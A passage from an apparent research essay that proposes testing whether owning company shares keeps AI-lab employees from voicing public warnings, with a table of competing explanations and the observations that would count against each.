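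Anthropic's listing offers a cleaner test of whether owning shares keeps employees quiet. Researchers could count how many employees leave with a public warning in the year before and the year after staff become free to sell their shares. They could then compare the change with OpenAI's over the same period, since any event that alarmed the whole industry would affect both companies.

For each explanation, the last column of the table below gives an observation from 2027 onwards that would count against it. "Older cases" marks explanations that predate the AI evidence, and "AI record" marks those fitted to that evidence afterwards.

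| Explanation | Drawn from | Who will speak | About what | To whom, and in what form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce expertise | Older cases | Company staff and evaluators with early access | New abilities of particular models | The public, in technical reports | Academics without early access are usually first to identify such dangers |
| Secrecy | Older cases | Unnamed staff | Unreleased models | Journalists and officials, in leaks and confidential reports | Named staff often publish details that their employers wanted to keep secret |
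| Type of employer | Older cases | University researchers | Published research | The public, in papers and interviews | Company researchers who see the same danger are just as likely to say so publicly |
| Fear of going first | Older cases | Groups of colleagues | Severe but unlikely dangers | The public, in joint letters | Most new alarms come from individuals whom nobody has preceded |
| Bargaining power | AI record | Scarce researchers | The AI race and their own employers | The public, in signed posts | Easily replaced staff speak under their own names just as often |
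| Permission from the top | AI record | Staff whose executives share the worry | AI in general | The public, in letters that employers endorse | Staff keep signing after executives change their position |
| Recruitment | AI record | Staff of companies founded over safety | AI in general | The public, in posts and letters | Staff who joined for other reasons speak just as often |
| Shares | AI record | Anthropic staff who have become free to sell | Their employer's conduct | The public, in resignation statements | Such resignations rise no faster at Anthropic than at OpenAI |
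| Legal protection | AI record | Staff responsible for safety | Legal breaches and catastrophic risks | Managers and officials, in confidential reports | Protected staff make no more of these reports than unprotected staff |
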